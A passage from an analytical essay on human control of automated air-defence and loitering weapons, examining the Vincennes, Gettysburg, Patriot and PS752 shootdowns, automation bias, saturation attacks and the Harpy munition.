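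A ship in such waters may have to decide whether to shoot at a crewed aircraft. Speed and height are much less informative in that case, and the captain has to judge what the pilot means to do. Rules of engagement distinguish between a *hostile act*, which is an attack that has begun, and *hostile intent*, which is the threat of an imminent attack. A commander has to infer hostile intent from behaviour such as a closing course or silence on the radio.

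The American rules in the Gulf required positive identification before a ship could declare an aircraft hostile and fire, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. After the attack on the Stark, commanders stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. A supplement to the rules stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." It also warned that a suicide attacker would probably seem to behave normally until the last moment. The warning was sensible, but it made it difficult for an innocent pilot to appear harmless by flying normally.

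### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes after the cruiser opened fire, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was routine but 27 minutes late. It was climbing in its assigned air corridor, and its transponder was sending a code in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

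Investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times below are in Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A track over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away, sending a Mode III code | An operator checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at about 6,200 feet, still sending only Mode III | An operator sees a military Mode II code, and others hear that the aircraft is an F-14 fighter |
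| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors that an F-14 is approaching and that it means to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the aircraft |

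About 290 people were on board, and all of them died.

The F-14 label probably began with a small mistake at one console. To read an aircraft's transponder, the operator had to set the equipment to the aircraft's range and adjust it by hand as the aircraft moved. He seems to have left it set to Bandar Abbas, and unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried the signal of a military aircraft on the ground there to the ship. The main Aegis system never recorded a military code from the Airbus. An officer suggested that it might be an airliner, and the captain, William Rogers, acknowledged the remark, but the aircraft remained labelled an F-14.

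The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The console of the operator who made them showed the aircraft's correct height, which was rising steadily. He repeated his warning at every gap on the voice circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the height on his own console but did not. Rogers was watching the gunboats. The large screens showed an aircraft's course and speed but not its current height, so he relied on what people told him.

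The inquiry offered *scenario fulfilment* as the most reasonable explanation: people who are convinced they know what is happening may discard or misperceive data that does not fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and standing orders required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

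In Boyd's terms, the failure was in the orient step. The ship observed the airliner accurately from take-off to impact, the captain's decision made sense given what he had been told, and the missiles did what he wanted. But the crew misinterpreted what the ship had observed, and after that very little could have changed their minds. They took the lack of an answer to their warnings as a sign of hostility, but five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners did not normally answer, and the wording often left it unclear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, argued in his review that neither a civilian code nor flying in an air corridor would have proved much, since an attacker might use either as a disguise. Each argument has merit, but together they leave an airliner with almost no way to show that it is civilian.

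The timetable on board could have led the crew to think the aircraft was an airliner. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while the F-14s had flown about one patrol a day in the preceding week. Before considering any other evidence, a departing aircraft was therefore much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gun battle gave the crew some reason to revise those odds, but they seem to have ignored them altogether.

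The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had nearly the same information. Its operators saw the aircraft climbing, and at least one of them took it for a regular passenger flight. An officer aboard judged that it was no threat to the Sides because it was sending out no radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and he turned his attention to something else. The comparison is a bit unfair to Rogers, since the Sides was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, it suggests that people could read the data correctly in the time available.

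How much time Rogers had is debatable. Seven minutes passed between detection and the order to fire, far longer than a sea-skimming missile would allow. He knew of the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes, but the review by US Central Command put the time he really had to decide at under a minute. He also had a deadline only because the airliner had been mistaken for a military aircraft. He wanted to fire before it got much closer than 10 miles because Iranian aircraft might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

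Rogers and the task force commander both approved the engagement, the commander on the condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. The commander's approval added almost nothing, because he relied on the same false label and had no time to check it.

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted properly on what he knew. Crowe also argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because it had started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it. Readers may want to discount these conclusions about blame, since the US military was judging its own officers. Crowe had said, in the first public account of the incident, that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted that account with Fogarty's finding that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor.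 The technical findings deserve more trust, because the tapes contradicted the crew's account.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crowe doubted that one more piece of information would have settled the question. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers's doubts had already led him to hold fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile mark, and a correct report of a steady climb would have strengthened them.

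### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake. It carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, it was in the Red Sea protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. It fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One crew ejected just before the missile destroyed their jet. The second missile missed the other jet by about 30 metres. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

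The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults behind the mistake. The system for telling friend from foe was failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

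The crew, like the equipment, was poorly prepared to identify the jets. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning that night's strikes. Its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return. Some observers on board believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when the jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", the crew was expecting missiles rather than friendly aircraft.

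A quick veto might have prevented the second shot. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but according to Air Force Times the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles were in the air within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could only have prevented further shots. To use a veto, a person has to realise something is wrong and be sure enough to act, which is difficult while the confusion that caused the shot continues.

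The Navy's investigators were much harsher on this captain than Fogarty had been on Rogers. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). That reliance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates did not speak up firmly enough.

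Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that an operator on board correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but that the report got stuck in the computer system. If so, a spoken warning might have prevented the loss. The claim needs better evidence than a blog, though it fits the known weaknesses of the ship's systems. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and found that the problem with identification signals affected ships across the fleet.

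The Vincennes crew misread good data, while the Gettysburg's crew trusted data that had gaps. On the Gettysburg, observation therefore failed as well as orientation, but people could again have caught the error while orienting. A crew that knew the identification system was unreliable, or that jets were due back, would have had good reason to recheck an "unknown" track near its own carrier.

### Would more automation have helped?

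Montgomery argues that well-designed automation might defend a ship better and also distinguish more reliably between fighters and civilians, provided that people can predict and understand what it does. The paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound destroy an American destroyer. Aegis could have responded in time, but the crew had set it to wait for permission, and they had under five seconds left when the alarm sounded. Montgomery thinks policymakers have overestimated both the time available and the reliability of human judgement.

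The time budget supports the first half of this, at least for fast sea-skimming missiles. People can also err by stopping a shot they need. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* describes a June 2017 test in which a sailor wrongly marked an incoming ballistic missile target as friendly, which made the interceptor destroy itself.

The Vincennes case at first seems to strongly support the second half. Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code throughout. One of the rules loaded that day would have labelled a track "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots. The Airbus never flew above 13,500 feet or much faster than 380 knots, so a machine that fired only on such a rule would not have fired on it.

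The crew could instead have turned their own standing orders into a doctrine statement, so that Aegis would engage any aircraft from Iran that came within 20 miles and did not answer warnings. Aegis would then have fired at the airliner at 06:52, more than a minute before Rogers did. Rogers hesitated at that point because the aircraft was sending out no radar signals, and nobody would have thought to include that reason in the rule. Automation would have removed the misreading of the altitude but kept the prejudice against aircraft coming from Iran.

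The Gettysburg case is worse for Montgomery's argument. An automatic system would have received the same faulty identification data as the crew. It might still have spared the jets if its limits on speed and height had been tight enough, but it could not have taken into account that friendly aircraft were due to land unless somebody had entered that information. The officers Montgomery interviewed distrust the automatic mode partly because they do not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact, and partly because they know that coasts and turbulent air can produce false radar contacts. False contacts are worst in crowded coastal waters, where a wrong shot is most likely to kill civilians.

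Automation may be more useful for helping a crew understand the situation than for deciding whether to fire. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Software could also have compared the aircraft's height with its height a few seconds earlier and warned the crew that the spoken reports were wrong. On the Gettysburg, a prominent alarm that the identification system had failed might have helped more than a better algorithm for choosing targets. None of these measures would take the decision away from the captain, and all of them would work within the minutes that the crews had.

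Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators making specific targeting decisions understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise what the machine proposes. Both cruisers' crews fell short on at least one of these requirements. The requirements are good ones for decisions about firing on crewed aircraft, when operators often have minutes to decide. But if they mean scrutinising every shot, no crew can meet them against a missile travelling at 900 metres a second, and complying would mean leaving the Phalanx off.

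Doctrine statements already let a captain set different levels of control for different tracks. A crew could permit automatic fire at very low, very fast inbound objects and require approval for anything that flies like a crewed aircraft. This rule would have protected Flight 655, which was high, slow and climbing. It would protect a low-flying jet less reliably, because a fighter can fly at the height and speed of a cruise missile. To protect returning aircraft, the crew would also have to know when and where to expect them and suspend automatic fire in that part of the sky.

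## Ground-based air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Flight PS752

Crews who defend airfields and cities against missiles can have as little time to react as a warship's crew, and they often work in much busier airspace. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot system shot down two friendly jets in eleven days. In January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down an airliner with 176 people on board. The Patriot crews trusted their computers too much, while the Iranian operator seems to have made the fatal judgement largely without a computer's help.

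### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and an operators' control station. It can fire at aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how people control the battery, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot and similar systems.

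In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise it (human approval). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (human veto). Operators can also abort a missile already in flight.

The operators mostly see the computer's conclusions. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a round map display with an engage button, an override, and lights that are green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. The crew can query a track's identity, change the mode, and switch launchers between standby and ready. But once they choose automatic mode, which Hawley calls mostly an all-or-nothing setting, they have few ways to influence how the system selects engagements.

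An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war people would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates much lower, among airliners and returning fighters, where its rules were too "brittle", meaning they worked poorly on unusual or ambiguous tracks.

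When the US Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to direct each step of an engagement. The war gave the Army great confidence in the system. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 warning about this confidence, but it had no effect.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

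At 02:48 local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning over Kuwait from a mission in Iraq, killing both crew members instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the jet was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun descending towards its base.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired.

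The symbol was wrong because the target profile was too broad. Its criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield near the battery could also meet those criteria. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Two systems for identifying friendly aircraft could still have saved the Tornado. The Tornado's encrypted system, Mode 4, had a fault, probably a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The investigators suspected that this was partly because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring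 battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

A minute is long enough for a person to study a track. If this crew had used more of it, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. They could have switched off the radar to make such a missile lose its way, but then nobody at the battery would have been watching for ballistic missiles.

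US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes, which seems right. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a theory in which operator error is a product of the work environment, and accidents usually happen because the controller's picture of a process no longer matches the process. Boyd would have called this a failure of orientation. An air defence system has to be able to cope with a fault as ordinary as a broken transponder.

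### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give commanders a chance to check the target again.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of how it happened. According to a Central Command summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

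In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and the radar had not mistaken the jet for a missile. The officer in charge at battalion level, wanting only to prepare, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared where the missile should have been, and found the F/A-18.

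Hawley's account explains more than the official summary, which left open how trained operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. But Hawley's account rests on one expert's reconstruction, and the two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire.

Each version shows a weakness in human control. If Central Command was right, the second battery's report deserved little weight, because a similar radar running similar software can easily repeat the first one's mistake. If Hawley was right, the officer in effect gave approval without knowing it. The target profile also no longer protected anyone after launch, because the interceptor's seeker could lock on to an object that the ground computer had never classified as a target.

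The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Why a small error rate was too high

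The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the interceptions clearly worked and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused injuries or damage.

The board found three main problems behind the friendly-fire incidents. The Mode 4 identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was also suited to a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days in Iraq it faced nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

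Suppose the system wrongly fires at a friendly sortie with probability *p*. With *F* friendly sorties, the expected number of mistaken engagements is *Fp*. If it also engages all *H* enemy missiles, the share of its targets that are friendly is

*Fp* / (*Fp* + *H*)

The table uses *F* = 41,000 and *H* = 9.

| Chance of firing at a friendly sortie | Expected mistaken engagements | Share of targets that are friendly |
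|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row matches what happened. Patriot left about 99.995 per cent of friendly sorties alone, yet two of its eleven targets were friendly. Two events are too few to measure the rate well, and many of the sorties may never have come near a battery. The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower than the rate per sortie.

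The same error rate would matter much less in the war the automatic mode was designed for. If an enemy fired 1,000 missiles while 500 friendly sorties were in the air, the expected number of mistaken engagements would be about 0.02. A test of how accurately a system classifies objects therefore cannot show on its own whether automatic fire is acceptable, because that also depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft will be flying nearby.

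The board wanted a working identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control by operators. Corridors reduce the number of aircraft that can be mistaken for missiles, and a tighter target profile would reduce *p*. More operator control reduces *p* only if operators catch the machine's errors instead of always agreeing with the screen.

### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

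After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching for rare events, and that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

In 2003, about 60 Patriot batteries operated for 30 days, a total of 1,800 battery-days, and made two mistaken shootdowns. At that rate, a single battery would average one every 900 days, or about two and a half years of continuous war. Most operators would never experience one, and a long run of success would seem to confirm that they could trust the system.

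False tracks were probably much more common than mistaken shots. In a press report held by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a journalist with a Patriot unit, described operators seeing "spurious targets" labelled as ballistic missiles and wondering whether they were real. If so, crews caught some of the system's errors or waited until they passed, and counting only the two shootdowns would understate how often the system was wrong.

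Hawley adds that an operator who mostly watches gets less practice at running an engagement, and so takes longer to notice that something is odd and work out what is happening. Automation also gives operators more to monitor, and they must know how the software produces its results in order to challenge them. It therefore tends to require more training, but the Army had cut both training and crew experience after 1991. Hawley thinks that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one in practice, whatever the rules on human control.

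Someone outside the crew may find it easier to notice a mistake. When USS Gettysburg fired at American jets in 2024, the carrier group's staff got the first sign of trouble from their lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on what others had labelled an enemy missile, according to Air Force Times.

Hawley advises that training start by getting crews to accept that the system makes mistakes. They should build trust through experience, learning which situations it handles well and which need a closer look. Instructors should give them difficult, ambiguous cases. Before 2003, training consisted largely of "rote drills", which left operators as likely as the software to fail in unfamiliar situations. Simulators help, but it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene.

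The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that operators still moved on before they were really proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley's preferred models are aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control, where people stay wary of small errors for years, but few armies organise their air defence units that way.

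### Flight PS752, 8 January 2020

At about 02:00 Tehran time, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops. Expecting a counterattack, it put its air defences on the highest alert. The units it had placed around the capital included a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. The airspace above Tehran stayed open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from the city's Imam Khomeini airport at 06:12, and the Tor fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

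Iran blamed the operator, whose unit had moved shortly before 05:00 without realigning its equipment to north. An early Iranian report put the error at 107 degrees, according to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, and the final report put it at 105. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast, but on the operator's display it seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

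Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) sets out the sequence of events, using Iran's timings where nothing contradicted them. The operator probably mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile at 06:13:56. At 06:14:19 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message never arrived. He fired at 06:14:39, and the missile exploded 17 seconds later. A second missile followed at 06:15:09.

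The operator therefore had at least 43 seconds, and spent 20 of them waiting for an answer. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had "10 seconds to decide", but he might have been counting only the last part of that time. A real cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would have covered almost 11 kilometres in 43 seconds, so the operator had some reason to feel he was running out of time.

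A rotated display gives the wrong direction for an aircraft but doesn't affect the distance, height or speed shown. An airliner climbing steadily after take-off doesn't look much like a cruise missile, which usually stays low. The operator might have noticed this, as the Vincennes crew might have noticed that Flight 655 was climbing. In both cases, the expectation of an attack seems to have shaped how people read the data.

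Iran's standing order required the operator to hold fire unless the coordination centre gave permission. This is a strict form of human approval, with a safe default if communications fail. It did not work because the operator could still physically fire without permission. A lock controlled by headquarters would have enforced the order, but it would also have left the unit defenceless whenever the link went down. The link did fail. Canada's investigators found no evidence of jamming and thought that an overloaded network or overworked staff could explain the failure.

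The investigators put most of the responsibility on people above the operator. Military authorities had cleared the flight before it started its engines, so somebody in the system knew an airliner was about to take off. Iran had judged the risk of misidentifying flights from the airport "low", kept the airspace open and issued no warning to airlines. The US aviation regulator had banned American carriers from Iranian airspace two and a half hours before take-off, but its notice did not reach the Ukrainian airline.

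Four earlier flights took off on paths similar to that of PS752 after the Tor had moved, and Iran and the Canadians disagree about whether the unit was operating at the time. Iran says that it was on standby until 06:07, which would make PS752 the first departure that the operator tracked with the misaligned display. The Canadians think that the unit was probably operating all along. If so, earlier airliners would also have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator's superiors missed several chances to discover the error.

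Canada lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations from Iran, so it was not a neutral investigator. It also lacked Iran's full access to the evidence, the crash site and the witnesses, but Iran left the military's conduct out of its accident investigation. Canada's criticism of Iran for leaving its airspace open is convincing because it depends mostly on facts that Iran admits.

The legal dispute continues. Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash* reports that Iran told the International Court of Justice its forces had fired "inadvertently and due to human error". Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom say Iran has refused to accept legal responsibility, according to International Court of Justice (2025) documents.

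| | Tornado | F/A-18 | PS752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile |
| Source of the error | Broad software criteria and no identification reply | A missile track in the computer, possibly caused by interference | A person's reading of a misaligned display |
| Link to command | Relay through another battery | Working, but the order may have had an unintended effect | Message not received |
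| Time to decide | About 60 seconds | Probably seconds | At least 43 seconds |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 | 176 |

More automation could have prevented the Iranian shootdown if software had checked the radar's alignment or matched the track with the list of departing flights. In the Patriot cases, a more sceptical crew could have helped. In all three shootdowns, the crews lacked a reliable, independent source of information. The Tor operator made the decision to fire himself, so requiring a Patriot crew to approve each launch, instead of only allowing it to veto one, would not necessarily have prevented a similar disaster.

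### Saturation: many threats and one operator

Hawley accepts that some attacks require a high degree of automation. In a saturation attack, an enemy sends so many missiles or drones at once that defenders cannot deal with each one properly. An operator who distrusts the machine and checks every shot may then let missiles through.

If *n* threats arrive together and the time budget is *T* seconds, one operator has *T*/*n* seconds for each. The warship example assumed that an operator needs 15 seconds to study and approve a shot, and 5 seconds to stop one that is obviously wrong. On those assumptions, an operator with 60 seconds can approve shots at four targets or check twelve for obvious errors. With 40 targets, the operator has 1.5 seconds for each. The operator can still check twelve, but the other 28 shots go ahead unexamined, so the veto is largely a formality.

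An operator facing a stream of attacks runs out of time sooner than this calculation suggests. An operator who needs an average of 15 seconds per track can in theory handle four a minute, but tracks arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and checking times, the average time from a track's arrival to the end of its check is *s*/(1 − *u*), where *s* is the average checking time and *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. At 3.2 tracks a minute, *u* is 0.8 and the average is 75 seconds. The operator is already too late for a typical track, even though they are free a fifth of the time.

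More operators would help if they have good information and don't all check the same track. Commanders can also let people make decisions about groups of targets. For example, after confirming that a sector contains no friendly aircraft, they can permit automatic fire there for five minutes. In a dense attack, setting such a limit in advance is likely to give people more control than a veto that nobody has time to use.

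Mixed drone and missile attacks are now common. On the night the Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an F/A-18, its carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones amid reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. From 28 February 2026, missiles and drones struck at the Gulf states and Jordan, according to Gulf News' *Iran attacks threaten global aviation, UN aviation body ICAO says*. ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, condemned Iran for violating seven countries' airspace in these attacks.

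Those countries include the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which have some of the world's busiest international airports. Crews there could face saturation attacks in crowded skies like those of 2003. In a large raid, any given track is more likely to be hostile, but defenders may also send up fighters to hunt the drones, which puts more friendly aircraft close to the targets. Closing the airspace protects airliners but not the fighters.

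Slow drones allow more time to approve shots. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, enough for one officer to approve shots at 26 of them one after another. A missile at 900 metres a second covers the same distance in 22 seconds. If the system allows it, as Aegis does, a commander could therefore require approval for slow tracks and permit automatic fire only at fast ones.

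Interceptor drones, which Ukraine has used in large numbers, make it easier to keep a person involved. They are small, cheap aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. A pilot often steers by video and can see the target before impact, which no Patriot operator can do. The design also limits the harm an interceptor can do, because one with a top speed of around 300 kilometres an hour cannot catch an airliner at cruising speed, though it could hit a helicopter or a light aircraft. But if every interceptor needs its own pilot, defending against a raid by hundreds of drones takes a great many pilots, which gives developers a strong reason to automate the last part of the flight or all of it.

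### Has air defence lowered the standard of control?

Bode and Watts argue that automation has lowered the standard of human control. Their evidence is a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a closer study of four involved in shootdowns, including Patriot and the Tor that hit PS752. They worry that the lower standard has become an unspoken norm, which could undermine the UN talks on autonomous weapons. If diplomats treat air defence as proof that current practice is acceptable, they may adopt a standard that operators already cannot meet.

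Hawley's experience supports much of this. American law and policy have long required "positive human control" of automated missile defences, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Bode and Watts add that even rigorous training cannot completely solve the problem, and that operators are currently set up to fail.

The history is less one-sided than Bode and Watts's thesis suggests. After 2003 the Americans tightened control over Patriot, first by taking away its authority to fire and later by adding checks. Bode and Watts acknowledge some changes in tactics but see no fundamental rethink. PS752 also fits their thesis awkwardly, because a person made the fatal decision, against orders.

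The main counterargument is that air defence saves lives and often has no good substitute. None of the nine missiles that threatened Patriot's defended areas in 2003 killed anyone. Some might have missed anyway, so nobody knows how many people Patriot saved. Still, an army under missile attack can hardly switch off its defences until operators have time to deliberate. Shelters and dispersal reduce casualties, and attacking launchers may prevent some strikes, but none of these stops a missile already heading for a city.

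This is a good argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles during a heavy attack, but a much weaker one for shooting down the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, with a broad target profile, missing codes and almost no view of the surrounding airspace. The Army could have improved everything except the time available without weakening its defence against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts are right that calling such an operator a safeguard gives a false impression of control. The legal requirements they propose for operators would have been practical in that case. In a dense missile attack, however, an operator cannot correct a badly chosen mode, target profile or airspace restriction in a second and a half, so the law would also have to cover the people who make those choices.

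## Loitering munitions: searching for targets after launch

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It can circle over an area, in some cases for hours, before it dives onto a target and explodes. It falls between the bridge strike and the frigate's gun. Its users have time to plan when and where to launch it, whereas an air defence crew can't choose when the missiles arrive. But the users may not know what it will hit, and it may find its target later, when nobody is watching.

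### One object, a named group or a whole class

People can use the same aircraft in three quite different ways.

- *One object.* A pilot sees a tank on video and marks it, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres.
- *A particular group.* Staff have photographed six missile launchers parked along the edge of an airfield and send six munitions at them. Software may decide which munition takes which launcher, but people have examined all six.
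- *A class of targets.* Staff give the weapon a search area and a target profile, such as "self-propelled gun", and it attacks whatever matches. Nobody has seen the gun it will hit, and there may not be one.

A weapon like Roorda's tank-hunting platform, which is sent against a class of targets, has to do part of the observing, orienting and deciding itself.

Unless the targets in a named group stay still or somebody keeps watching them, an attack on that group can become an attack on a class of targets without anyone noticing. Suppose a seventh launcher drives onto the airfield after the munitions are launched, or a fire engine parks where one of the six launchers stood. If the munitions could hit either vehicle, staff have in effect authorised attacks on a class of targets within a small area, even if the order lists only the six launchers.

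### Harpy, the established example

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is the best-known weapon that searches for a class of targets, in this case air defence radars. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal paper, describes how it works, largely from the manufacturer's account. Before launch, people load a library of radar signals and set a search area. Harpy flies to the area, circles, and compares any radar signal it picks up with the library. If one matches, it dives onto the source without further human approval. If the radar switches off before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack.

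Harpy can spend about two and a half hours searching for a radar. Crews normally fire an ordinary anti-radiation missile at a radar they have already found, and its short flight leaves little time for something to go wrong.

Harpy's target profile is unusually good because the signal the weapon detects is most of what makes the object a military target, and civilians have little reason to run an air defence radar. The profile can still fail if its library of radar signals is wrong, or if a neutral country nearby has the same model of radar. It also doesn't include any information about who is near the radar.

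IAI's *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and advertises its success in combat, but a sales brochure is poor evidence of how often a weapon hits the wrong target. Elsewhere IAI presents being able to launch Harpy without knowing where the target is as an advantage. This helps against radars that move and hide, but it leaves users entirely dependent on the target profile and search limits to avoid a mistake.

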